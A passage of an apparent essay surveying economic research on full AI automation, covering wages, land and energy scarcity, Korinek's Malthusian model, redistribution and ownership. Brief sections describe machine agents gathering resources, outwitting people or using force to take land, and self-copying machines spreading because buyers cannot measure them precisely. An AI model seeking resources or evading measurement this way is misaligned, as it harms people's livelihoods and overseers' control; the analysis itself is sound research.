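They also have doubts about the supply of compute. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. The graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If computers got only 8 percent cheaper each year, Hanson's fully automated economy would grow by roughly 14 percent a year instead of 45, and wages would take eight or nine years to halve.

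Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues for a permanent role for physical labour. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find effortless, such as crossing a cluttered room, can require much more computing than tasks they find hard, such as algebra. Bara says that Restrepo assumes every task needs the same amount of compute, but in Restrepo's model this amount, α, varies from task to task. Bara's actual change is to make α infinite for some essential physical work.

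Suppose output depends equally on mental and physical work, each with an exponent of 0.5, and machines can never do the physical work. Workers then receive half of all income however much compute there is, and their wages grow with the economy. But if physical work can be automated, even at very high cost, labour's share eventually falls to zero.

In Bara's numerical example, physical work lasts about 92 years, but that estimate deserves no weight. The example treats the world's computing operations per second as a yearly total, which understates capacity by a factor of about 30 million, and it assumes a workforce of only half a million people. The theorem is correct, but it is hard to see which task could satisfy it. Human bodies already do all of this work with ordinary matter and about 100 watts, so it would be surprising if no machine could ever do it at any price.

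### Does comparative advantage protect people?

Many economists respond to fears of automation by citing comparative advantage. The economics writer Noah Smith applied this principle to AI in 2024. He argued that compute is scarce, and an hour of it used for one job is unavailable for another. So even if machines are better than people at every job, machines should be used where their lead is greatest and people should do the rest, possibly at high pay.

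Suppose a bank of chips can draft ten contracts in an hour or teach two lessons. A person can draft a tenth of a contract in an hour or teach one lesson. The chips are a hundred times as good as she is at contracts but only twice as good at lessons, so her comparative advantage is in teaching. If a contract sells for $100, the chips earn $1,000 an hour from drafting. Teaching a lesson would take them half an hour, in which they could have drafted $500 of contracts. She can therefore charge almost $500 for the lesson, far more than she could have earned without AI.

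If firms build so many chips that the price of a contract falls to 20 cents, an hour on the chips earns $2. A machine-taught lesson then costs $1, so she can't charge more than that. The chips are still a hundred times as good as she is at contracts and twice as good at lessons, so her comparative advantage hasn't changed, but her pay has fallen to about one five-hundredth of what it was.

Korinek made this point two years before Smith's essay. When Pethokoukis (2022) raised comparative advantage in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek*, Korinek replied that it shows both sides can gain from exchange but does not guarantee that the weaker side can live on the terms it gets. The farm horse was in the same position, since it could cost more to keep than its work earned. Restrepo adds that specialisation can break down. If one trading partner is large enough, it makes both goods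 and its costs set the price of each. With enough chips, AI would do both the teaching and the drafting.

Smith's argument works while compute is scarce enough to have better uses than replacing people, and Korinek's reply applies once compute is no longer that scarce. Which one applies is an empirical question, because it depends on whether uses for compute grow faster than the supply of chips.

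For most of computing history, the supply of computing grew faster than valuable uses for it. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, said in a June 2026 discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that as chips steadily improved under Moore's law, the value of a given amount of computing halved every eighteen months. Recent prices have moved the other way. According to Patel, renting an H100 chip costs more than it did three years earlier, even though newer chips are better and far more plentiful. He attributes this to smarter models, which make each chip more useful. This gives Smith's case some support, but three years in the middle of a construction boom is a short record, and prices may have risen because factories haven't caught up with demand.

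Even the $1 lesson would not necessarily mean poverty. Machines would also make many goods cheaper, so a dollar might buy a lot of clothing or software. It would help much less with rent unless land became cheaper too.

### Work that people value because a person does it

Some jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls these jobs the *relational sector* in the essay *What will be scarce?* The sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists and craftspeople when their presence is part of what the customer is buying. A doctor might leave the paperwork and even the diagnosis to software and still earn a living by explaining the result to a frightened patient.

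As people get richer, they change what they buy. Farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now, because food became cheap and people spent the savings on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

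Those figures show that rich people buy more services, but not that they want humans to provide them, since until recently there was often no alternative. For the second part of the argument, Imas relies on experiments in which people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44 percent in value when it was the only copy, and an AI-made one gained 21 percent. (On the podcast, he went further and said that scarcity made no difference to the AI print.) This is evidence that people value some human-made objects differently, but art prints are very different from nursing home care, and Imas says that economists lack the data to tell which jobs are relational.

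Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a tireless machine with the skills of the world's best therapists. In his model, enough compute can make up for the lack of a human, so even therapists' wages have a ceiling. Thompson and colleagues respond with the example of sport, whose appeal depends on human struggle. Robots could run a faster 100 metres, but few people would watch. The two examples are compatible because patients mainly want to get better, while spectators want to see what a person can do. Far more of today's jobs resemble therapy than sport in this respect.

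The share of spending that goes to human work also depends on what else people can buy. Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist in 1400 predicting how people would spend their money as they grew richer. Knowing only goods like horses, yurts and yogurt, the economist might have expected people to buy all they wanted of these and spend the rest on singers. Instead, people invented many new goods, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Trammell expects something similar from AI, though he says it could go either way. If machines stop producing new things that people want, spending will shift towards human work.

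Pay can be high even when labour's share of output is small. If output grows a hundredfold and labour's share falls from 60 percent to 3 percent, total wages are still five times as high as before. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial.

Human-only work can multiply the income people get from other sources but can't replace it, because the customers also need money. Patel points out that machines have no desire for a human barista, so people would mostly sell these services to one another while spending part of their income on machine-made goods. Suppose people spend 80 percent of their income on each other's services and sell nothing to the machine economy. If they receive $1 trillion a year from property or public payments, their wages settle at $4 trillion, because 80 percent of the combined $5 trillion comes back as pay. Without that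 outside income, a fifth of their money leaves with every round of spending until none is left for wages.

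## When would machines price people out of land and energy?

Machines would price people out only if human income fell relative to the cost of the land and energy people need. Restrepo finds that wages settle at the cost of the compute needed to replace a worker, but this does not determine what those wages would buy. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider an economy in which some necessities are in fixed supply.

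### Machines can build everything except land

Korinek and Stiglitz start with the equation Y = F(K, H + M). Output Y depends on labour and on capital K, such as factories and lorries. Labour is the sum of human labour H and machine labour M, as in Hanson's model. They assume that doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

A new machine worker adds its own output to the economy, but it also makes labour more plentiful relative to capital. This lowers existing workers' total wages and raises capital owners' income by the same amount. If the wage of a thousand existing workers falls by one cent an hour, together they lose $10 an hour, and the owners of the factories and lorries gain $10 an hour.

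Owners then have a reason to build more factories. Once capital has caught up with the larger workforce, each worker has as much equipment as before, and the wage can return to its old level. Human workers are no poorer than they were, even though human labour's share of income still falls towards zero because machines do more and more of the work.

This mild outcome depends on machines being able to build more of everything that production needs. They can build factories and other machines, but not land. As labour and capital multiply, each worker has less land to work with, so her marginal product falls. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a factor in fixed supply, such as land, eventually limits growth, while real wages fall and the factor's owners receive the gains. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, land's share of income keeps rising, and long-run growth depends entirely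 on getting more out of each acre.

Workers can also lose when production needs no land, because they still have to live somewhere. Suppose a nurse's wage buys as much food and clothing as ever, but the owners of machines have become rich enough to outbid her for a home near the city centre. She moves further out and spends more of her day commuting.

Wages can't fall forever, since a worker who can't afford to eat soon can't work. If the marginal product of low-skilled workers dropped below their cost of living, employers would stop hiring them, and without public support they would be unemployed. Governments could prevent this by taxing land, since a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land.

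### The Malthusian race

In the last part of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz ask what would happen if people did not or could not own the machines. They adapt Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population grows until there is barely enough food for each person. In their version, people and machine agents are two populations that need some of the same resources.

Machines have two advantages over people in competing for land and energy. They get better at producing things, and they get cheaper to reproduce. Raising a child takes about as much food and space as it ever did, while the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. Even without being greedy, a machine agent would achieve almost any goal more easily if it kept running, improved itself and gathered resources.

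People would probably enjoy the early stage of competition with machines for resources. Machines would at first raise prices only modestly, and mostly for things like silicon that people don't need much of. They would also sell people cheap goods, so most people would see only an unusually productive economy. People without useful skills would already be losing income, but owners of intellectual property and workers who could improve the machines would do very well. In 2017, Korinek and Stiglitz expected programmers to be among the winners.

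As machines multiplied, they would need more land and energy. They could outbid people, so the prices of both would rise beyond what ordinary incomes could cover. People might respond by living on less. Korinek and Stiglitz mention proposals for people to upload themselves into simulations that use less energy, or to take drugs that reduce their need for food.

The human population could then shrink without a famine. Couples who couldn't afford enough space or a good education for two children might have one or none. The decline would be slow. If women had 1.4 children on average, about two thirds of what a stable population needs, it would take roughly ten generations, or 300 years, for the population to fall from eight billion to 140 million. Prices could rise much faster than that, in which case people would be poor for a long time before the population shrank much. Many rich countries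 already have birth rates this low for other reasons, so a falling birth rate would not show that the race had begun.

The competitors might also be people. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a future in which the rich buy technology that makes them far more intelligent than everyone else. If the gap grew wide enough, enhanced people would be like a separate species and bid for land and energy as machine agents would.

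Korinek suggested in January 2018 that the race might already be under way, citing the high price of programmers and of land in Silicon Valley, and labour's declining share of income. He also suggested that technology companies were early machine agents, since they spend heavily on improving themselves and their shareholders have little control over them. *Accelerando* makes a similar leap from companies to machine minds. The evidence is thin, because an ordinary technology boom would also raise programmers' pay and local land prices. In the discussion hosted by Patel, Imas cited work by Atkinson which finds that labour's share hasn't fallen when the accounting rules are held constant.

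### A worked example

The simplest version of Korinek's 2018 model, which treats people and machines alike, has only one product. It serves as food for people and as parts and power for machines:

Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

Y is output and T is the fixed factor, which could be land or energy. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are how productive each person and machine is. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T as rent. Each person and each machine has a subsistence cost. A population grows when its income per member exceeds this cost and shrinks when that income falls below it, so in the long run income just covers the cost.

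Korinek gives the formulas without numbers, so these values are only illustrative. Let α be 0.3 and T be 1. A person's productivity is 1, a machine's is 10, and both have a subsistence cost of 1. The total amount of work is E = Lₕ + 10Lₘ. Output is E^0.7, and rent is 0.3 of output. A person's wage equals her marginal product, 0.7 × E^(−0.3), and a machine's is ten times as high.

**Without machines**, E is simply the number of people. The population stops growing when output equals what everyone needs:

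Lₕ^0.7 = Lₕ, so Lₕ = 1

The land supports one unit of people, which could stand for a million or a billion. Each person earns a wage of 0.7 and receives 0.3 in rent. A labourer who owned no land would not earn enough to live even in this economy.

**If machines own the land**, they spend both their wages and the rent on building more machines. If there are no people, they stop multiplying when output equals what the machines need:

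(10Lₘ)^0.7 = Lₘ, so Lₘ = 10^(7/3) ≈ 215

E is therefore about 2,154 and output is about 215. A person looking for work would be offered a wage of 0.7 × 2,154^(−0.3), or about 0.07, which is 7 percent of what she needs to live. She also receives no rent, so nobody can survive.

**If people own the land**, machines have only their wages to live on. They multiply until a machine's wage has fallen to its subsistence cost:

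10 × 0.7 × E^(−0.3) = 1, so E = 7^(10/3) ≈ 656

Output is 656^0.7, or about 93.7, and people collect 28.1 of it in rent. Each person earns a wage of 0.1 and so needs another 0.9 in rent. The rent can support 28.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 31 units of people. The 62.5 machines use the rest of the output.

| | No machines | Machines own the land | People own the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supported | 1 | 0 | 31.2 |
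| Machines supported | 0 | 215 | 62.5 |
| Output | 1 | 215 | 93.7 |
| Total rent | 0.3 | 64.6 | 28.1 |
| Human wage | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

Human wages are far too low to live on in both economies with machines, so people's survival depends on whether they receive the rent from land. They die out if they don't own the land, but their population grows thirty-fold if they do. Landowners could also keep their population at 1 and each have about 28 times what they need to survive.

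These figures treat people as a single group that shares the land equally. If a few families owned all of it, everyone else would have only the wage of 0.1 and would be in nearly the same position as if machines owned the land.

In this model, keeping a machine on land that people own benefits them only if it produces at least 1.43 times as much as a person with the same subsistence cost. Below that level, each added machine reduces the number of people the land can support. Above it, landowners gain from every improvement in the machines. If machines become 20 times as productive as people, the number of people the land can support rises from 31 to 149 if people own it. If machines own it, the wage offered to a person halves to 0.035.

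### Three ways to escape

Korinek concludes that, with three exceptions, the marginal product of human labour and the number of people both tend to zero in the long run as machines keep improving.

People avoid being priced out of land and energy if they keep all the property rights. In the example, this protects the population, but wages keep falling as machines improve.

The example also suggests that people don't need to own all the land. If they permanently own half of it and machines own the rest, about 24 units of people can live. If they own only a tenth, 6.5 units can live, compared with 1 unit if they owned all the land and had no machines. More machines make land more valuable, so even a small holding brings in a large rent. As long as people keep any fixed share of the land, their numbers in this example rise as machines improve. They die out only if they lose their share altogether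 or it keeps shrinking.

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018) says that machines might buy that share because they are more productive or more patient than people. A machine that will wait a century for its return can offer more for a field than a person who wants to retire on it. Machines might also take resources by outwitting people or by force. Computer viruses already take processing power and electricity without paying, though they aren't conscious and don't want anything.

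People also avoid being priced out if machines have no use for the fixed factors that people need. This could protect farmland for a long time, because computers need no soil or rain and can run in deserts that nobody farms. But computers need energy, and a field can hold either crops or solar panels. The owner will choose panels if an acre earns more from powering computers than from growing food.

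The Earth receives far more energy from sunlight than people use. Korinek and Stiglitz put human energy use at about 0.1 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but the true figure is closer to 0.01 percent, roughly 20 terawatts out of 173,000. From that level, energy use could double thirteen times before it reached the total. This would take more than four centuries at 2 percent annual growth, which doubles energy use every 35 years. If energy use doubled every eighteen months, it would take about twenty years, so a machine economy growing that fast would soon compete with people for sunlight.

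The remaining way for people to avoid being priced out is for human labour to stay essential to something that machines need. This is true today, since machines can't run a chip factory or a power grid without people. If Bara is right that some physical work can never be automated, it will always be true. But Korinek's condition doesn't specify how many people the machines would need. If a thousand inspectors were enough, and millions of people could do the job, competition among them would push the inspectors' pay down, and everyone else would have no work.

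Korinek rejects as a fallacy the common suggestion that companies' need for customers would also protect people. An economy needs buyers, but these can be machines buying parts, power and more land. In the example, the machines that own the land produce 215 units of output and use all of it themselves.

### Could pay fall below the cost of food?

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch, Barnett (2025) estimated the chance of one part of this scenario, human wages falling below subsistence, at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He defined AGI as technology that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work.

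Barnett's near-term worry is that AGI could multiply faster than the equipment it needs. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take an enormous effort. Many new machine workers would have to share the existing railways and factories, so each additional worker, human or machine, would add less to output. However, the same machines could build equipment faster and invent better technology, and both would push wages up. He thinks these effects could keep wages rising for many years.

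Barnett doesn't expect technology to make up for limited land and energy forever. If productivity grew by 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, while the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Progress must therefore slow eventually, and after that machines would keep multiplying while the supply of land and energy would not grow. In an economy with only human workers, starvation eventually stops wages from falling further because it reduces the number of workers. Machines that need fewer resources than people remove this limit on how far wages can fall. Barnett imagines computers filling so much of the solar system's land that a person's wage no longer buys enough food.

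The argument from physical limits is sound, but it doesn't establish when machines would price people out, because productivity could grow a thousandfold before coming anywhere near those limits. Barnett's estimate of a one-in-three chance within 20 years therefore depends on his near-term worry about scarce equipment, and it is a guess rather than a result of the model.

Jason Crawford, in the Roots of Progress newsletter, called the scenario unrealistic and asked who would buy all the goods if nobody could earn a living. He questioned why Barnett counts AI as labour when it is a tool that people own, like a power loom. More tools have raised wages throughout the industrial era. Crawford expects AI to replace people gradually, starting with jobs such as customer service, while workers move up to managing teams of machines. Once machines can manage too, people would still be the owners and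 act as a kind of board of directors for the economy. He also finds it absurd to worry about wages in a civilisation that has reached the limits of physics, since it would be rich enough to meet everyone's needs.

Classifying AI as capital doesn't change the result much. In Korinek's formula, a machine lowers wages by doing a worker's job, even if the machine is someone's property. Power looms, by contrast, raised wages partly because they needed people to run them. Great wealth wouldn't protect everyone either. In the worked example, output rises 215-fold when machines own the land, and people get none of it.

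Crawford's argument about ownership is stronger, and Barnett largely agrees with it. Barnett was forecasting wages, not welfare, and he expects people to live comfortably on investments, public payments and charity. He adds that they might lose their wealth to confiscation or revolution, and could not then support themselves by working. Crawford complained that Barnett saves this point for the very end, but Barnett also makes it in a note in his introduction, where he adds that he is not predicting starvation.

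### Why machines could also raise wages

Trammell agrees that full automation would greatly increase output and greatly reduce labour's share of it. Wages depend on both, so they could rise or fall. He considers whether machines are perfect substitutes for people, and what happens to output when the amounts of labour and capital both double. Output might exactly double, which economists call *constant returns to scale*. It might less than double if land is scarce, or more than double if a larger economy allows more specialisation.

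| When labour and capital double, output | Machines are imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Exactly doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Suppose machines can produce everything alone but still produce a little more with human help. One of Trammell's formulas for this case is Y = (√M + √H)², where M is machine capacity and H is human labour. If H is 1 and machine capacity grows from 100 to 10,000, labour's share of output falls from 9 percent to 1 percent. But output grows so much that the wage rises from 11 to 101.

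If machines are perfect substitutes for people and land is scarce, however, the same growth in machine capacity cuts the wage from 0.05 to 0.005 under Trammell's formula for this case, Y = √(M + H). Korinek's example and Barnett's argument both rely on these conditions. Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions were almost exactly his own.

Trammell also explains why, contrary to a common intuition, workers could still earn a good wage if a machine could do an hour of their skilled work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. That kilowatt-hour would be very valuable, so power companies would charge a lot for it.

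Suppose a computer can use one kilowatt-hour to do work worth $25, and the supply of electricity can't grow. The price of a kilowatt-hour would rise towards $25, and a household that used ten a day would face a bill of $250 a day. The worker could be priced out of heating her house even though her wage had not fallen. If power companies can build more plants cheaply, the price of electricity falls back towards the cost of generating it, but cheaper machine work then pulls down her wage. Whether she can afford heating therefore depends on how easily the energy supply can grow, as well as on her wage, which is at risk if machines can do her work for less.

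Wages could also fall when no input is in fixed supply. Trammell imagines that investors can put capital either into tools for human workers or into production that needs no workers. As the second option becomes more profitable, they put less into tools. If capital and labour matter equally in human work, doubling the productivity of worker-free production leaves each worker with a quarter of her former tools and half of her former wage. To keep the wage steady, technology would also have to double workers' productivity. A carpenter could lose her van and power saws this way even if land stayed cheap.

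Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable assumption for now, because natural resources account for only a small share of total spending. The size of that share greatly affects how soon scarce land would hurt workers. In Korinek's formula, with a land share of 0.3, the total amount of work must grow tenfold to cut the human wage in half. With a share of 0.05, it must grow a millionfold. If the total amount of work doubled every eighteen months, the wage would halve in five years with the larger share and in thirty with the smaller.

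A small land share therefore delays the fall in wages but doesn't prevent it. In the example where people own the land, the human wage ends up at 0.1 whatever the land share is. This is because machines multiply until they earn only their subsistence cost, and a person does a tenth as much work as a machine. The delay could be shorter than the present share suggests. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that if other inputs are poor substitutes for land, its share will rise as everything else becomes abundant.

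### When cheaper goods make land more expensive

People might also outbid one another for land because machines have made everything else cheap. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, a 2026 preprint by Song Zichen of City University of Hong Kong, works out when this would happen. In Song's model, people buy machine-made goods, ordinary goods and the use of land. Total land rent rises only if total spending on machine-made goods falls after automation makes them cheaper.

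Suppose people have 100 units of resources and always spend as much on land as on ordinary goods. They use 60 units for machine-made goods, which leaves 40 for ordinary goods, so land rent is also 40. Automation then halves the resources needed for each machine-made good. If people buy a third more of these goods, they use only 40 units, which leaves 60 for ordinary goods, and land rent rises to 60. If they buy three times as many, they use 90 units, and land rent falls to 10.

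Whether land becomes more expensive therefore depends on how much people want machine-made goods. If they soon have all the clothes and software they want, they will spend their savings on houses. If machines keep producing new things worth buying, as Trammell's story of the Mongolian economist suggests, people may have less money left to bid up land.

Giving money to the poor doesn't necessarily make land more affordable in this model. If a poor family would spend more of an extra $100 on land than a rich family would, transferring the money raises the price of land. The poor family still gains, but it loses some of the money to higher rent, and tenants who receive nothing also pay more. Owning land has a more direct effect. If people spend half their money on land and half on ordinary goods, a family with a thousandth of all purchasing power other than land can afford a thousandth of the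 land if it already owns that much, but only half as much if it owns none.

Song used AI extensively for the derivations, code and writing, and according to the preprint, its human authors must still check all the proofs. The result about rent is simple enough to check by hand, as the example shows, but it assumes that people divide their remaining money between land and ordinary goods in a fixed proportion. The numerical experiments use invented values, so they are not evidence about real land prices.

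Song's model also leaves out competition for land from machines, because it assumes that automated goods are made without land. Real computers need sites and electricity. If people tripled their use of AI, they would have less money to spend on houses, but the companies providing the AI would need more land and power. Land and power prices could then rise even though people were spending more on machine-made goods.

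## Could people live on what they own, and would machines let them keep it?

A family that owns land is partly protected when land prices rise. Shares in companies, power stations and the machines themselves could give similar protection. People whose work had become worthless might then still live well on income from property, provided they owned enough of it and nobody could take it away.

### Rich owners and poor machines

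The economist Bryan Caplan once discussed this future with Hanson, and they found they agreed about nearly everything except how to describe it. Caplan quotes Hanson's version in *What the Future Holds*, a post on the blog Bet On It. Hanson says the few future humans who are not robots might keep a high standard of living, but most creatures recognisably descended from us will live near subsistence. In Caplan's version, humans will live far above subsistence, alongside many more intelligent machines that earn just enough to keep going.

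Hanson and Caplan both expect wages to fall to subsistence for people and machines alike. They expect people to be richer than robots because people will own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while robots will have only their wages. Caplan calls this "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who thought that population growth made people richer in the long run. Hanson counts machine minds among our descendants, so he expects most of our descendants to be poor. Caplan points out that if robots feel nothing, living on subsistence wages does not deprive them.

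Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, also expect wages to collapse while most people become much richer. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have an interest in an optimistic answer. Their example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce. Only citizens can claim most state benefits, which include a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month and early retirement at 50. They think full automation would put most people in the position of Qatari citizens, with perhaps thousands of robots working for each person.

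Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could lower the pension age to 18 and pay adults more than $150,000 a year on average. The arithmetic is about right, since paying some 270 million adults that much would cost roughly $40 trillion, and ten times present federal revenue is around $50 trillion. But most federal revenue now comes from taxes on people's pay, which would bring in very little once machines did the work. To fund the payments, the government would have to move nearly all taxation to property and profits.

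Qatar is also a better example of rent than of automation. Its citizens live well mainly because the state owns a huge gas field, and the migrants lack the power to take it from them.

### People who own nothing

Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives might lead dreary lives or even starve, though they think this risk is small for citizens of rich democracies.

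Many people would start with little or no wealth. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42 percent owned no shares. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. If wages disappeared and every kind of property became equally productive, incomes would be as unequal as wealth is now. That would exceed the highest income Gini on record for any country, which was 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

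Poorer families are also likely to hold worse investments. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell expects a cheap house to be a bad investment because it contributes nothing to making robots, computers or energy. But owning a house can protect someone from being outbid for a place to live. An owner with no mortgage pays no rent, so she can stay where she is even if machines drive up the price of every other plot in the city. She still needs money for food, electricity and property tax.

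People in poor countries would have less wealth to live on. These countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but that stops helping once machines no longer need workers. Trammell expects each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Natural resources would help a few places, but they earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

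People without property would depend on others to share. Barnett and colleagues are optimistic, because public social spending in rich countries has risen from under 10 percent of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent, and the rich have not managed to stop it. They compare the end of work to the end of child labour. Once machines had made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments built schools and banned the practice.

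Carvalho (2025) reads the same history differently in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, arguing that governments built welfare states to head off socialist revolution at a time when factories and armies needed the population. An elite with robot workers and robot soldiers would have little reason to pay for other people's schools or give them a basic income. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, presents this as a catastrophe worth preparing for, not as the most likely outcome. The child labour comparison fits his account at least as well as the optimistic one, since the children who stopped working had parents to support them, while adults who lose their jobs to machines have no such obvious source of support.

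Trammell thinks a democracy could redistribute more easily after full automation than before it, because it would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and because voters think inherited wealth less fair than high pay. It is less clear whether democracy would last, since robot soldiers could make revolutions much easier to suppress. Trammell suggests that people might keep some political power because they could still cause destruction, even if nobody needs them to produce anything. This offers little reassurance, because governments would try hard to keep dangerous weapons out of ordinary people's hands, and most voters would want them to.

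### Growing richer and affording less land

Even people who start with property can lose ground to owners who save more. Suppose total wealth grows by 45 percent a year, the rate in Hanson's model, because machine agents reinvest everything they earn. For every $100 that people own, they earn $45, spend $5 on living and reinvest $40, so human wealth grows by 40 percent a year. After 20 years, human wealth has grown more than 800-fold, but total wealth has grown almost 1,700-fold, so the human share has halved. After a century, that share is 3 percent of what it was at the start.

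These people can buy hundreds of times as much of anything that machines can make without limit. But if land prices rise in step with total wealth, the amount of land that all human wealth could buy also halves every 20 years, even though people in this example spend only a ninth of their income.

The rising prices mostly hurt people who rent, who have to move, or who have more children than their land can house.

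The faster savers could also be rich people. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the rich own an ever larger share of wealth because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past. When there are more tools than workers can use, each extra tool earns less, so accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages. Robots need no workers, so this effect would disappear. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most studies find that firms have difficulty replacing labour with capital, but he finds it plausible that robots will make it easy.

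Small savers may also be limited to worse investments. Private companies, which most ordinary investors can't buy into, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell adds that how people invest matters as much as how much they save. In the long run, most wealth should go to investors who roughly follow the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on each bet so that money grows fastest over a long series of bets. Someone with a 60 percent chance of winning an even-money bet should stake a fifth of her money each time. If she stakes 1 percent, her money grows about a tenth as fast, and if she stakes everything, she is soon ruined. A machine could follow the rule for a century without panicking or having to withdraw money for household expenses.

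Copying can dilute people's income too. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, considers what happens if every new person, upload or AI receives a share of a common pool. Suppose a fund pays $100 billion a year to a million people, or $100,000 each. If uploads qualify and the number of claimants doubles ten times, each gets about $98 a year. The fund could avoid this by making parents provide for their offspring, so that an upload could copy itself only by dividing its own share.

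### Taxes and property that people can't sell

Korinek and Stiglitz think governments should compensate workers who lose from automation. They argue that this would only reproduce what a perfect insurance market would have done. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, the inventors would now be paying the workers. No such market exists, partly because people can't write contracts about machines that nobody has thought of yet.

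Governments could raise the money by taxing rent on land and other fixed factors, which is where the gains from automation eventually go. Trammell objects that such a tax can't raise more than the rent, because nobody would own land that cost more in tax than it earned. Natural resources earn about 5 percent of income, so the tax would raise too little to limit inequality, which is Trammell's main aim. It might still raise enough for people to live on. If output grew a hundredfold, 5 percent of it would be five times what the world produces today. The tax would also raise more as land became scarcer, when people would need the money most.

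A land tax could force people out of their homes if machines bid up land values and the owners had little other income. Sharing the revenue equally among people would prevent much of this, since a family with an average amount of land would get back at least as much as it paid.

Trammell proposes a tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, along with taxes on big inheritances and grants to people who inherit little. The capital tax would slow growth, and owners would try to avoid it by investing elsewhere. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital and only one introduces the tax, so that all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the untaxed country would need more than eight years to accumulate twice as much as the taxed one. At 45 percent, it would need about thirteen months. Investors might also build in international waters or in space.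 Countries would therefore need to agree on the tax, and a tax haven that attracted most of the world's machines could become too powerful for the others to punish.

A more direct idea, from Korinek and Stiglitz, is a law that would stop people from transferring their land and other resources to machines. People already own some of the resources that machines would want, and under such a law they could keep using them however high the market price rose. Korinek and Stiglitz call the result a human "reservation". People use energy up, so they would instead need permanent rights to a regular supply, or an income that kept pace with energy prices.

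Without a ban, many people would sell, and each might have good reasons. Suppose a field earns $1,000 every year, indefinitely. A buyer who wants a 5 percent return will pay $20,000 for it, but a machine that accepts a 1 percent return will pay $100,000. If the machine can also triple the field's earnings, it will pay $300,000. The owner would have a strong reason to sell, but if she then spends the money, her grandchildren will inherit neither it nor the field. Trammell mentions a limit on how fast people may spend their assets, to protect heirs who will have no wages. *Superintelligence 17* cites a proposal for the government to buy all citizens a portfolio of shares when they turn 18 and forbid them to sell it for a while.

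These rules would have drawbacks. A person who can't sell her field can't swap it for a flat near her daughter. Letting people sell only to other people would solve that problem, but someone could then buy land on a machine's behalf.

### How machines could come to consume for themselves

Machines could end up using everything even if people owned all the machines and controlled their electricity. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how this could happen in an ordinary competitive market.

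In their model, machines use a fixed supply of electricity to make new machines and goods for people. A machine lasts for one round of production. A well-behaved machine makes exactly one replacement and then spends the rest of the round making goods. Each new machine runs a copy of its maker's software.

In an invented example, H units of machines share one unit of electricity and produce 4H/(H + 1) units of output. One unit of machines produces two units of output. One of these replaces the machines and the other goes to people, which is the most they can get. Three units of machines produce three units of output, but replacing the machines uses up all of it and leaves people with nothing.

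Suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.01 replacements. It still makes 0.99 units of goods, so hardly anyone notices. If it keeps getting the same electricity, it has about 21,000 descendants after a thousand rounds, while a normal machine still has one. The faulty line takes over, and later errors that make machines copy themselves even more spread in the same way. The economy drifts towards three units of machines and no goods for people.

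If buyers understood each machine's software perfectly, the market could prevent this. Copies of a faulty machine would sell for nothing, so the firm that owned it would give it less electricity and its line would die out. If buyers couldn't tell machines apart, the faulty ones would get as much electricity as the others and spread.

Ely and Szentes find that when buyers can measure only approximately how many copies a machine makes, better measurement does not protect people unless it is perfect. As faults get smaller, the market's penalty for them shrinks faster than the advantage they bring. If, for illustration, a fault of size d brings an advantage of d and a penalty of 500 × d², a fault of 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses 0.05, so it dies out. A fault of 0.001 gains 0.001 and loses only 0.0005, so it spreads. A stricter penalty would eliminate that fault, but small enough faults would still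 spread.

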